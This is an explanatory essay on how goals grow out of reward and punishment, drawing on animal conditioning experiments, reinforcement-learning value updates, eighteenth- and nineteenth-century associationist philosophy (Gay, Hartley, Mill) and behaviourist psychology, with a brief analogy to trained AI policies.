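# How goals grow out of reward and punishment, and whether they can outlive them

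## What reward, value and goal mean, and how to test whether they have separated

People, other animals and many computer programs learn from reward and punishment by repeating what has gone well and dropping what has gone badly. Yet many things adults pursue, such as money, fine workmanship or a reputation for honesty, are neither bodily pleasures nor escapes from pain. Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to explain how goals like these arise in an agent (anything that observes and acts, such as a rat, a person or a program) that began with only pleasure and pain, or only a numerical score. They disagree about whether the learned goal remains a means to the old reward or the agent can go on pursuing it after the reward has gone.

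A rat sees a light come on, and then food arrives. After many such pairings, an experimenter gives the rat a lever that only switches on the light, and the rat presses it repeatedly. It may want the light itself, or it may want the food and take the light as a sign that food is coming.

### Reward, value, ends and means

Food is a *primary reward*, meaning that it strengthens the behaviour that produced it without any earlier learning. Pain is a *primary punishment*, which deters behaviour, also without earlier learning. For an AI system, the counterpart is the number that training assigns to what it does. How strongly food motivates the rat depends on a *drive*, an internal state such as hunger that pushes an animal to act until something relieves it. The light was neutral at first, but once the rat will work for it because it came with food, psychologists call it a *conditioned reinforcer*.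 Money is the usual human example. As the review *The amygdala* explains, money has no primary worth, yet people work for long periods to save it and will learn a new skill if the pay is good enough.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) splits what an agent needs for a deliberate choice into two parts. The first is a map of consequences, for example that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The second is a *reward function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself, say 10 for the chocolate and 0 for the open fridge. An outcome with a nonzero number is an *end*. The open fridge is at best a *means*, something the agent seeks only because it leads to something else. Many things are both, like running for a person who enjoys it and also does it for health.

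The *value* of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, so opening the fridge brings a reward of 0 but has a value of 9 (0.9 × 10). Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that people who build learning programs often treat highly rewarding situations as end goals and high-value ones as subgoals. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it covers both. For example, a volunteer who follows a psychologist's instruction to read words and ignore their colours has a goal, but may care only about feeling capable or impressing the psychologist. The question about the rat is whether its reward function gives the light a reward other than zero, or whether all of the light's value comes from the food.

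Watching the rat press will not settle that. Single reward numbers mean nothing by themselves, as Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They matter through the ranking of possible ways of behaving that they add up to, and anyone can double all of them without changing a single choice. Different reward functions can therefore lie behind the same behaviour. Suppose that one rat gives food 10 and the light 0, and another gives food 10 and the light 3. While the light brings food, both press. An experimenter can tell them apart only by spoiling the food or by breaking the link between the light and the food. (Abel and Ho also recount a proof that some divisions of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable fit no reward function that looks only at the present situation. So the reward function is a useful description of what an agent is after, and perhaps an incomplete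 one.)

The same puzzle arises in AI. A trained system's *policy* is the part that turns observations into actions. If the policy picks actions because it expects them to score highly, the system is a *reward-seeker*, like the rat that presses for food. The system may instead pursue something that accompanied high scores in training, as the light accompanied the food.

### Origin, dependence and experience

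The rat came to work for the light because the light had been paired with food, but that goal may or may not still depend on the food. We can test this by making the food worthless to the rat and seeing whether it stops working for the light. Similarly, someone who came to like money because it bought dinner may or may not keep collecting banknotes after the state that issued them collapses. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for cases where an adult motive grew out of an earlier one and no longer depends on it.

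Whether the agent experiences the goal as worth having for itself is a separate question, and behaviour is weak evidence about it. Rigoli points to the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, on which "wanting" a drug (being driven to get it) can separate from "liking" it, so that an addict at an advanced stage craves something that gives little pleasure. Rigoli asks how the reward function forms, which is a question about wanting. If a rat keeps working for the light after the food has gone bad, the experimenter has learned something about whether the light's value to the rat depends on the food, but almost nothing about how the light feels to the rat. We can ask people why they want something, but even a sincere answer may be wrong.

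One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A goal might feel worth having for its own sake even though it depends on reward at every moment. Or it might persist after its reward is gone, but only as a compulsion that doesn't feel worthwhile.

### Habit and goal-directed action

If the rat keeps pressing after the experimenter has spoiled the food, it may be doing so out of habit in that cage rather than because it is attached to the light.

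Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if the animal acts on knowledge of what the action leads to and wants that result at the time. A *habit* is a response established by past reward, which a cue triggers whatever the result is worth now. *Hierarchical Action Control* treats the two conditions as tests. A goal-directed action changes if an experimenter changes what it causes or what its result is worth.

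The *devaluation test* changes the value of the result. The experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless to the animal, either by letting it eat its fill or by following the food with a drug that makes it ill. The experimenter then sees whether the animal still presses. In the other test, contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but comes just as often when the animal doesn't press as when it does. An animal that was pressing in order to get food then presses less.

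Abel and Ho describe the same flexibility in terms of the goal, which combines with whatever the agent learns. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it starts to stretch without first being rewarded for it.

Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that an experimenter who calls a behaviour a habit should show that a particular cue controls a particular response, as well as ruling out a goal with the devaluation test. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a habit. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out one account, in which a habit rests on a remembered estimate of how much reward an action has brought in a given context. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* rejects that account because such an estimate keeps tracking the rewards, whereas a true habit runs regardless of outcomes.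 An agent may also tend to repeat whatever it has done often, regardless of reward, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* models such a tendency. An agent can therefore persist because it has learned that something is valuable or because it has done the thing many times, and only the first reason bears on whether a new goal has formed.

The experiment with the light avoids this confusion because the rat never pressed the lever for food, so it has no old lever habit. *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reported that rats learn to press for the cue even when the experimenters spoil the food before the lever appears. Because this pressing is new, it can't be an old habit. It looks goal-directed, with the cue as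 the goal. So when devaluing the food changes nothing, that can point to a habit in one design and to a new goal in another, and readers need to check which outcome the action was aimed at. Disconnecting the lever from the light would be a further test. A rat that wants the light should then give up, while a rat pressing out of habit would continue for a while.

### How a stored value grows and fades

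How could a rat come to work for a light whose food it no longer wants? The simplest answer is that it keeps a running estimate of how good the light is and does not look behind the estimate. That estimate is a *stored value* (the technical literature often says "cached value"): a number that only new experience changes. Psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known rule for how it changes in 1972. Each time the light appears,

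V becomes V + a(R − V)

Here V is the light's stored value, R is the reward that follows, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. R − V is the prediction error, the gap between the reward the rat received and the reward it expected. Each update closes a fixed fraction, a, of that gap.

Suppose a is 0.5, the food is worth 10, and the light's value starts at 0. The first pairing leaves a gap of 10, and half of that raises the light's value to 5. The next gap is 5, so the second pairing raises the value to 7.5, and the third raises it to 8.75. If food followed the light half the time, the value would eventually hover around 5, the average reward.

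A rat that plans, by contrast, remembers that the light leads to food and checks what food is worth to it when it chooses. Dolan and Dayan call this *model-based* control, because the animal consults an internal model of what leads to what. Choosing by stored values is *model-free*. Planning is laborious because the possibilities multiply with every step ahead. Stored values avoid that work but can be out of date. In the table, the planner is sure after one pairing that food follows the light, and it stays sure until it sees the light with nothing after it.

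| Event | Reward that follows (R) | Stored value of the light afterwards | Planner's value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, then food | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Light, then food | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Light, then food | 10 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Experimenter spoils the food; no light | none | 8.75 | 0 |
| Light, then nothing | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Light, then nothing | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Light, then nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

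The fourth row is the devaluation test. The planner's value drops to 0 at once because the planner multiplies by the food's current value, which is now 0. The light has not appeared, so the rule has not run and the stored value is still 8.75, which means a rat that relies on it will still press.

The last three rows show *extinction*, the fading of a learned response when reward no longer follows. With R at 0 the gap is negative, and the stored value halves at each showing. The speed depends on the learning rate. At a = 0.1 the value takes about seven showings to halve. At a = 0 it never changes, as in a program whose developers have stopped training it. An animal that never sees the light again will also keep its old estimate indefinitely, even if the food has become worthless.

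Temporal-difference learning, which Dolan and Dayan treat as the standard form of model-free learning, replaces R with the current reward plus the stored value of the next situation. A tone that regularly precedes the light therefore gains value from the light, and whatever precedes the tone can gain value from the tone, so value spreads backward from the food to earlier cues.

Real animals can both plan and act on stored values. Rigoli interprets the evidence as showing that a cue can be valuable both as a pointer to food and in its own right, and complains that most mathematical models of conditioning, including the Rescorla-Wagner rule, capture only the stored value. Both kinds of value can appear in one experiment. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, rats went to the food cup less after the sugar was devalued, but they did not go to the cue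 that had signalled it any less. A cue can also bring to mind either the particular food or only a general good feeling, and Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* that either is enough to make a rat work for the cue.

### Two kinds of independence

A goal can be independent of reward in two senses. Devaluation tests whether it depends on what the reward is worth now, and extinction tests whether it depends on the reward ever coming again. The stored value in the table is independent only in the first sense, because it can persist after the reward loses its worth but fades with experience once the reward stops coming.

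An end in the full sense would have both value and a reward of its own. Suppose the light had acquired its own reward, worth 3, during training. Then R is 3 even when no food follows, and under the same rule the light's value falls towards 3 and settles there. The rat would keep pressing, perhaps less vigorously, for as long as it liked the light.

Rigoli is more willing to call the light an end, which on his account it becomes when the stored value it gained during the pairings later enters the reward function. He thinks it is too strict to exclude stored values from a reward function by definition, because anyone who accepts that learning can change reward functions must allow some way for learned values to enter them. That seems a fair reply to an argument from definition, but it leaves open how durable such an end is. If the light loses its value after appearing a few times without the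 expected reward, it is an end only in a fairly weak sense.

The reviews differ on how long conditioned reinforcers last. Rigoli reports that they gradually stop motivating choice when the animal keeps meeting them without the primary reward, while *The amygdala* describes them as strongly resistant to extinction. Even when a response fades, the learning behind it may survive. After a response to a cue has died out in one chamber, it can return when the animal meets the cue in a different one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gives each cue a single number, does not predict this. Rigoli says it is still an open question whether the same holds for a cue that an animal works to obtain.

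Extinction is also the less precise of the two tests. A planner that repeatedly sees the light come on without food will conclude that the light no longer predicts food, and it will stop pressing too. If the pressing stops, the experimenter therefore cannot tell whether a stored value has fallen or a plan has changed. Only pressing that persists is informative, and even then the experimenter has to check whether the agent has merely been slow to learn.

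Devaluation cleanly separates the planner from the stored value, provided that the experimenter withholds the food during the test. If the spoiled food followed the light, the rule would run with R at 0 or below, and the stored value would fall along with the planner's, removing the difference between them. When pressing produces the light, each press is also an extinction trial, because the rat sees the light with no food after it. These trials lower the stored value that the test is meant to measure, so early presses are more informative than late ones.

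The food must also have lost its value to the agent. In an experiment that Rigoli describes, rats that had only ever eaten a food when hungry kept pressing for it when full, until they had tasted it on a full stomach. Loss of value is even harder to establish in people. In a common design, volunteers press keys to earn two snacks and then eat one of them until they are sick of it, and the researchers count continued pressing for that snack as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that volunteers don't have to eat what they earn. They may want the snack for later, or press because they are bored. A drop in the group's average liking for the snack does not show that each person stopped wanting it. Eating a lot of one snack can also reduce appetite for the other, which ruins the comparison between them.

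To address this, they used money, and made one of the two outcomes lose participants money after training. Some of the 107 students trained for one day and others for three. The extra training made no difference to how habitual the responses looked, and most participants behaved as people pursuing a goal would. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who kept responding for the losing outcome. This is a correlation, and some of the supporting analyses were not planned in advance, including one suggesting that people who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to persist. But the team found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two earlier snack experiments. Switching to the other standard test is not an easy solution with human subjects, given the failure that Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails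 to detect habit induction in humans*.

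## The philosophers' argument that means become ends

Philosophers were arguing about whether a means can become an end long before anyone ran a devaluation test. The fullest version of the argument comes from the British associationists, who held that experience builds the mind by linking sensations and ideas that repeatedly occur together. They claimed that a person motivated at first only by pleasure and pain can come to love money, or virtue, for itself. They drew their evidence from everyday life, and their favourite example was the miser.

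### Gay and the missing steps

The English clergyman John Gay is remembered for a single dissertation (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*), which appeared in 1731 as the preface to a translation of William King's *An essay on the origin of evil*. Gay was answering philosophers who thought people are born with a moral sense. Francis Hutcheson, the leading defender of that view, had pointed out that we approve of a generous act at once, without working out what we might gain from it. Gay accepted the observation but thought learning could explain it.

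His explanation starts from private happiness. Each person's happiness depends heavily on what other people choose to do, so everyone has a reason to encourage those who help them, and approving of them is one way to do it. With repetition, the idea of a generous act becomes pleasant in itself, and people approve of it without thinking of their own advantage. They can come to love virtue in the same way.

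Gay's example was money, which nobody is born wanting. A man first notices what money can do for him, and so he takes pleasure in having it. He then wants more, works for it, enjoys getting it and wants to keep it. Eventually he associates money with happiness directly, without thinking of the steps between them. He now holds on to money with no thought of using it, and may even sacrifice his happiness to get it. Gay added that such an association can last after the original connection has been forgotten or has ceased to exist. In effect, he was predicting that in a devaluation test the miser would go on prizing his money even when it could no longer buy him anything he wanted.

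Gay also compared acquired ends to theorems. A mathematician uses a theorem without going back to the axioms every time, and people likewise stop deliberating once they see that an act serves something they already regard as a means to happiness. He called these stopping points "resting places". The comparison suggests that acquired ends are less independent than the miser's love of money, because a mathematician who learns that the proof was wrong gives up the theorem. If acquired ends work like that, someone who sees that money no longer leads to happiness should lose interest in it, as a planning rat loses interest in the light once the food is spoiled. Gay's answer was that people forget they are using a substitute and take it for the real thing. But people can forget a reason and still need it. Someone who has saved for decades without asking why may stop when a friend raises the question,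 whereas a true miser would keep saving.

### Hartley's ladder

The physician David Hartley developed Gay's suggestion into a full psychology in his *Observations on Man* (1749). Young and Oldfield, in their encyclopedia entries *Hartley, David*, trace his theory to Gay, to John Locke's account of how simple ideas combine into complex ones, and to Isaac Newton's speculation that light sets off vibrations that travel along the nerves to the brain. Hartley began with bodily sensation, and wrote that a creature with only the simplest sensations might arrive at all the intelligence of the human mind.

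Hartley placed six classes of pleasure and pain above sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* sorts them into two groups of three, each with two basic orientations and a third that regulates the other two.

| Class | What its pleasures and pains concern |
|---|---|
| Imagination | Objects, such as toys or beautiful things |
| Ambition | How one looks in the eyes of others |
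| Self-interest | Balancing the demands of imagination and ambition |
| Sympathy | Other people and how they fare |
| Theopathy | God, or whatever the person takes to be divine |
| Moral sense | Keeping watch over sympathy and theopathy |

Each class supplies material for those above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child with new toys. At first the child enjoys playing with them, which is a pleasure of imagination. When other people admire the good child with the fine collection, some of the pleasure moves from the toys to the admiration and becomes a pleasure of ambition. The child then has to choose between playing with the toys and keeping them on a shelf for show, and weighing these options is a matter of self-interest. Hartley called this movement of feeling from one thing to another "transference".

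Hartley thought the step from self-interest to sympathy depends on disappointment. In his account, the lower pleasures inevitably produce what he called counter-associations, experiences of pain or indifference where a person had expected pleasure. For example, people absorbed in their possessions torment themselves over trifles, and chasing approval is hard work. These disappointments lead some people, but not all, to care less about possessions and status and to make sympathy and the love of God their main pursuits.

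Much of this resembles the stored values of the previous section, with transference as the backward spread of value and a counter-association as an extinction trial. But Hartley also claimed that the higher classes, once formed, "new-model" the lower ones. Someone who has come to care about others may see beauty in people she used to find plain, and her own hopes may become tied to the happiness of people she used to avoid. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't represent this, because under it the light gains value from the food but never changes what the food is worth. If Hartley was right, an acquired goal can alter the pleasures it grew out of, which makes it harder to say whether the goal still depends on the original reward.

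Hartley was sure that association would eventually bring everyone to love God. It is hard to see why, since what people come to love or hate depends on which things they happen to experience together. In one of his own examples, association leads to violence. A beaten child raises a hand to ward off a blow. The child's fear spreads to the signs of a coming beating, such as a bottle of gin or an angry word, and gradually turns into anger, until, as an adult, he uses the same gesture to hit his own child. Hartley also warned that people devoted to sympathy and to God can become bitter persecutors.

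His account of religious feeling may contain the best example of a feeling that outlasts its object. Children first imagine God as a man they have never seen. In many adults that picture has faded, and nothing definite has replaced it. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him, they may still feel fear, boredom or longing towards the blank it left.

Hartley's proposed mechanism was that sensations leave miniature vibrations in the brain, which he named "vibratiuncles", and that these join up when they occur together. He had no direct evidence for them. According to Oldfield, the chemist and Unitarian minister Joseph Priestley cut the physiology as worthless speculation when he republished the book in 1775. Hartley's theory of association still went on to shape British psychology in the next century. Readers evidently found the psychology convincing without the vibrations.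 They recognised the toys and the chase after status from their own lives, and would have done so just as readily if a quite different process in the brain were responsible.

### Why Mill needs the miser

Gay and Hartley used association to explain where moral feeling comes from. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used it for a harder task, trying to show that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end.

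Mill thought that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way. He argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Everyone desires happiness, so happiness is one end. But he claimed that it is the *only* end, so by his own rule he had to show that people never desire anything else. Yet he conceded that people want virtue as truly as they want pleasure, and some want money for its own sake. His proof fails if virtue and money are ends separate from happiness.

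Mill held that people who seem to want money or virtue for its own sake really do, rather than wanting it only for what it brings. Money in itself is no more attractive than a heap of glittering pebbles, and all its worth comes from what it will buy. Yet the desire to have it is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys fade. Power and fame are similar, except that they seem to carry some pleasure of their own from the start. Most of their attraction still comes from how greatly they help in getting everything else.

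Mill then argued that none of this introduces an end other than happiness, because when people come to desire something for itself, they desire it as one of the many parts of happiness. A music lover's enjoyment of music, in his view, is already part of their happiness rather than a means to it. Money can become a part in the same way, and so can virtue, which people originally wanted only because it led to pleasure and, above all, protected against pain.

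He welcomed the process. Without it, he thought, life would have far too few sources of happiness, because acquired pleasures can last longer than primitive ones and can even be more intense. He also thought that people should love virtue for itself, even when it does no good. In his view, a utilitarian should encourage the love of virtue as far as possible, because it makes people a blessing to others, but tolerate the love of money or power only up to a point, because it often makes them a menace.

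### Has the miser left pleasure behind?

G. E. Moore thought Mill's talk of parts was a trick. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks whether the miser's coins are supposed to be part of the miser's pleasant feelings. If they are, he says, we may as well say that a cab-horse is the same thing as St Paul's Cathedral. If they are not, the miser desires something other than pleasure, and it is false that people desire only pleasure. Moore concludes that Mill escapes the difficulty by treating a means to an end as part of that end, and so destroys the distinction between means and ends on which his whole theory rests.

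That conclusion is a little unfair because it ignores time. Mill holds that money begins as merely a means and later becomes part of the end, which is not a contradiction. But this still leaves open whether a miser who has come to want money for itself wants the coins or a feeling.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the next generation, answered that the miser wants a feeling. Since Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, he cannot literally mean that money is a part of it. Sidgwick attributed the phrase to loose writing in a popular book, and pointed out that the same passage also speaks of "sources" of happiness and of pleasure. On his reading, Mill is contrasting the state of mind of someone who values money only for what it will buy with that of the miser, who gets pleasure just from knowing he has it, with no thought of spending it.

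This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the change in the miser much smaller. Suppose that having the gold gives him a pleasure worth 3. On Sidgwick's reading, the miser's reward function still counts only pleasure. The gold was a means to dinners and is now a means to the pleasure of owning it, so he would have no reason to keep it if that pleasure disappeared. Moore takes "desired for itself" literally. On his reading, the reward function assigns the 3 to the gold itself, and the miser would go on wanting it after it stopped pleasing him. As long as the gold does please him, he behaves the same way on both readings.

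Another way out is to change what "happiness" means. T. H. Green, an idealist philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, thought that our idea of true happiness consists of getting the things we care about, rather than the enjoyment we have when we get them. On that definition, gold can be part of the miser's happiness. But the claim that people desire only happiness then comes close to meaning that they desire whatever they desire, and Mill defined happiness differently.

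We might try to separate the readings by offering the miser a choice. Either thieves take the gold and he goes on believing it is in the cellar, or the gold stays there and he believes it is gone. He should choose the theft if he wants only the pleasure of thinking himself rich, but if he wants the gold itself, he should keep it and be miserable. I suspect most people imagine him keeping the gold. Someone who thinks the miser wants only pleasure can reply that he has to choose beforehand, when the thought of thieves in his cellar is painful.

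That answer depends on a distinction that neither Moore nor Sidgwick draws in these passages, between being moved by a pleasant thought and aiming at a future pleasure. Mill's most careful statement, that we cannot desire anything except "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant", is about how the thought feels now. A miser could fit it while caring about nothing but gold, because the pleasant thought that moves him is about gold. He would no longer be aiming at pleasure, though he would still need it to be moved at all. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, Mill writes that people who desire virtue for itself do so because being conscious of it is a pleasure or being without it is a pain. That sounds more like Sidgwick's miser, and it is unclear from the text which version Mill held.

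### Self-observation as evidence

Mill says that his claim about desire is a question of fact, which we can answer only by practised self-observation, helped by observing other people. In the same paragraph he says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact. These statements are hard to reconcile. If desiring a thing just is finding it pleasant, no observation could show one without the other, so self-observation can't test the claim. If one could occur without the other, we should look at people in whom this seems to happen, such as an addict who craves a drug that has almost stopped giving pleasure. Mill could reply that going without the drug is painful, which his theory allows for, but he would then need some sign of the pain other than the craving itself.

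The miser is weaker evidence than he first appears, because he may hoard out of fear of poverty or because he enjoys being known as rich. He may also not know what he will need later, and then saving can be the better plan even if he doesn't value money for its own sake. The most telling detail in Mill's description is that the love of money can grow as the desires it serves fade. This is a rough natural version of the devaluation test, since a man who wanted money only for what it buys should want it less as he loses his taste for those things. But he is usually growing old at the same time, and he may reasonably fear illness and dependence more than he used to. A miser who knew his banknotes were worthless and still counted them every night would be stronger evidence. Gordon Allport later included a miser among his examples of functional autonomy.

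How much this matters depends on what each philosopher was trying to prove. Gay's opponents thought that only an inborn moral sense could explain why people approve of virtue without calculating. To show that another explanation was possible, Gay only had to describe a series of small, believable steps from private advantage to disinterested approval, not prove that anyone had actually taken them. Mill had to establish that *every* desire for something other than pleasure arose in this way and remains tied to pleasure. No number of examples like the miser could prove that, and a single person who wanted something without finding the thought of it pleasant, or its absence painful, would refute it.

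### Will, desire and habit

Mill anticipated and replied to an objection of this kind, which holds that people can pursue something other than happiness. The example is a person of settled virtue, who carries out her purposes without thinking about any pleasure in them and keeps going even when the pleasure has faded or the work brings her more pain than pleasure.

He grants all the facts, but argues that the virtuous person shows that will is different from desire. Will grows out of desire but can become independent of it, so that we may come to desire a thing only because we will it, instead of willing it because we desire it. He attributes this to habit, which is not unique to virtue. People do many trivial things from habit without noticing. Others act from habit knowingly and against their own better judgment, as someone with a harmful indulgence does. The virtuous person's habit differs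 from theirs only because it agrees with what she intends the rest of the time.

Mill also argues that the only way to strengthen a person's weak will to do right is to make them think of doing right as pleasant or of doing wrong as painful. The will works without either only later, once habit has taken over. Mill thought this independence was worth cultivating because feelings are unreliable, and both we and other people need to be able to count on our conduct. But he considered it valuable only as a means, not good in itself.

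This reply preserves his claim about desire but concedes a good deal about whether goals can outlive reward. A means can now change its status in two ways. Money becomes a new source of pleasure, and people presumably stop pursuing it for its own sake if the pleasure goes. They can keep pursuing virtue after the pleasure has gone, although on his account they then act from habit and no longer from desire. A critic may feel that he has simply decided to call a pursuit "desire" while it is pleasant and "will" once it isn't.

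Mill also uses "habit" in two senses. Some of his examples are habits in the previous section's sense, fixed responses to a cue, but the person of settled virtue is different. Suppose she has promised to visit a sick friend and the trains are cancelled. She borrows a car or asks a neighbour to go in her place, though she may never have done either before. A fixed response could not produce that. Her action is goal-directed, because she chooses whatever will keep the promise. Mill may be right that repetition made her purpose steady. But she can find new ways to pursue it, and if she holds to it when it gives her no pleasure, it looks very much like the separate end he set out to rule out.

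## The behaviourist account of an agent moved only by emotion

Mill started with adults who already loved money or virtue and reasoned back to the pleasures behind those loves. The behaviourists, psychologists of the early and middle twentieth century who explained conduct by its observable causes, started instead with an animal that has hardly any motives and asked how much of adult life they could explain on that basis.

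### A short list and a learning rule

The simplest agent of this kind has an inborn list of things that please or hurt it, such as food, warmth, pain and sudden loud noises. It also has a learning rule, which strengthens whatever it was doing just before pleasure or relief and weakens whatever it was doing just before pain. Nothing else motivates it. It has no inborn wish for knowledge or a good reputation, and can come to care about them only if they gain some appeal through association with things on the list.

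An agent moved only by emotion can look purposeful. Suppose a toddler drags a chair across the kitchen, climbs onto it and reaches into the biscuit tin. The taste of a biscuit first strengthened reaching into the tin. Being within reach of the tin then gained value, which strengthened climbing onto the chair. Standing next to a well-placed chair gained value in turn, which strengthened dragging the chair there. The sequence doesn't require a plan, because each step needs only the cue that the previous step produced.

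Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, built a software agent that learns in much this way. It moves around a grid on which lava scores −1, a roadblock −0.5 and food +1, and it sees only the squares next to it. The value of a situation is its own score plus the average value of whatever tends to come next. In one task, the agent has to cross a roadblock to reach food. At first the roadblock is worth −0.5, which discourages the agent from crossing. If it crosses a few times and always finds food on the next square, the roadblock's value rises to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the agent seeks it out. If food came next only a third of the time, the roadblock would be worth about −0.17 and the agent would avoid it. An observer would naturally describe the agent that crosses as accepting a small hurt to get food, though only the value it attaches to the roadblock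 has changed.

Behaviourists disagreed about whether emotion moves this agent. B. F. Skinner, the best known of them, defined a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour and refused to explain that effect by a feeling. Others held that fear and relief help cause behaviour, and their account is the one relevant to conscience.

### Learned fear, money and praise

If only inborn rewards and punishments moved people, a well-fed adult in no pain would do very little. This was a problem for Clark Hull, whose *Principles of Behavior* (1943) treated reward as the reduction of a drive. Hull calculated the tendency to act by multiplying the strength of a habit by the strength of the current drive, so even a perfectly learned habit produces no action when the drive is zero. To solve this, he proposed that drives can also be learned. If a neutral cue is often present when a drive arises, the cue starts to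 arouse a drive on its own, which Hull called a *secondary drive*.

O. Hobart Mowrer and Neal Miller developed this account for fear. A child burns her hand on a stove, and afterwards the sight of the stove frightens her. The fear is unpleasant, so anything that ends it brings relief, and the relief strengthens whatever she did to get it, such as backing away or asking her father to shut the kitchen door. Miller supported the theory by showing that rats will learn a new response just to leave a compartment where he had earlier shocked them. An agent can therefore keep learning new behaviour from one painful event long after the pain has stopped.

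Skinner's contribution on the side of pleasure was the *generalized reinforcer*, a conditioned reinforcer that has accompanied many different primary rewards, so its appeal does not depend on any one drive. His main example was money, and in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* he wrote that it reinforces people even when they do not exchange it for anything. *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) also lists attention, approval, affection and submissiveness from other people. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner observed that approval may be little more than a nod or a smile from someone who regularly provides many kinds of reward.

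This gives a simple explanation of why people seem to want money at all times. A token that buys only food is useless to an animal that has just eaten, but a token that also buys water and warmth stays useful unless the animal needs none of them. Money is very hard to devalue for the same reason. An experimenter who spoiled a man's taste for fine dinners would still have to spoil everything else that money can get him, including shoes, medicine and other people's respect.

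Skinner also made a stronger claim, that a cue paired with several kinds of primary reward becomes more valuable than a cue paired with one. Rigoli finds that experiments have given this at best modest support, and that nobody has definitively shown generalized reinforcers to have special properties. He has suggested instead that a cue's value depends on the number of contexts in which it predicts reward, so that money would mean more to someone who spends it in several town markets than to someone who always uses the same one. That idea hasn't been systematically tested either. Meta-analyses cited in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* find that teachers who hand out tokens tend to get large improvements in behaviour, but pupils can exchange those tokens for treats, so the results don't show that tokens have any appeal of their own.

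### A child who learns not to lie

Suppose a girl's parents punish her whenever they catch her lying. After a few punishments, the thought of lying makes her anxious. When she breaks a vase and her father asks about it, she begins to make up a story, feels the anxiety rise, and tells the truth instead. The anxiety fades, and the relief makes her more likely to tell the truth again.

This lesson can last for decades, even if her parents stop punishing lies when she is twelve. The anxiety would fade if she lied repeatedly and nothing happened, but she tells the truth, so she never finds out. Skinner thought that much of the behaviour people call irrational or compulsive consists of avoiding something that is no longer there.

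Mowrer's theory implies that valuing honesty and avoiding the anxiety of lying are the same for her. Lying now feels bad to her and telling the truth feels good, and in the theory, valuing honesty requires nothing more. A behaviourist could add that people who say they value honesty for its own sake probably learned to in the same way and have forgotten the lessons. Skinner would have kept the history of punishment in the explanation but left out the anxiety.

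The answer is less evasive than it sounds, because the critic must then say what the girl would do differently if she really valued honesty. A critic might suggest offering her a pill that would let her lie without anxiety. If she only wanted to avoid the anxiety, she should take it, since she could then lie painlessly when lying was useful. But the thought of taking a pill in order to lie is close to the thought of lying, and may well make her anxious too. She would then refuse the pill for the same reason she refuses to lie. The miser's choice between his gold and the belief that he has it had the same problem.

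A better test uses cases that nobody ever punished. Her parents punished only the lies they caught, so the pain followed a question from her father and a clumsy story as reliably as it followed a falsehood. The learning rule alone doesn't determine that she will learn to avoid falsehoods. She might learn to stay out of her father's way, or to tell better stories. Even if she does learn to avoid saying false things, she may still feel comfortable misleading a friend with a carefully chosen truth, which someone who cared about honesty would recognise as much the same offence. The behaviourist can say that her anxiety will spread to whatever resembles a lie, but then the theory has to explain what counts as resemblance, because two sentences can deceive in the same way without sounding alike.

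### Praise from someone the child loves

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that the behaviourists had explained how people learn to achieve their goals but not how they learn which goals to have. Minsky (2005), in *Part II. Attachments and Goals*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, describes a girl, Carol, filling a cup with mud. The fork doesn't work and the spoon does, so she learns to use spoons. When a stranger tells her off, she is frightened and runs to her mother, and she probably learns that this is a dangerous place. Then her mother calls the mess disgraceful. Carol is ashamed and learns that playing with mud was a bad thing to want.

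On this account, success and failure teach a child better methods for goals she already has, while praise or blame from someone she is attached to raises or lowers the goals themselves. Minsky called such a person an "imprimer", after the imprinting by which newly hatched goslings come to follow the first large moving thing they see. His proposed mechanism raises a goal only when a signal for praise arrives together with a signal that an imprimer is present. He thought evolution would favour this safeguard because, without it, any stranger could change what a child wants by praising her at the right moment.

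A behaviourist would reply that Carol's mother is a powerful source of reinforcement. She has fed, warmed and comforted Carol for years, so her approval affects Carol more than a stranger's. Minsky's best evidence against this comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who found that infants can become attached to other small children who have done nothing for their bodily needs. How quickly and intensely someone responds to an infant seemed to matter more than who provides the food. This counts against the idea that approval gets all its value from meals, but the behaviourist could add being held, or getting a quick response, to the list of inborn reinforcers without changing the learning rule.

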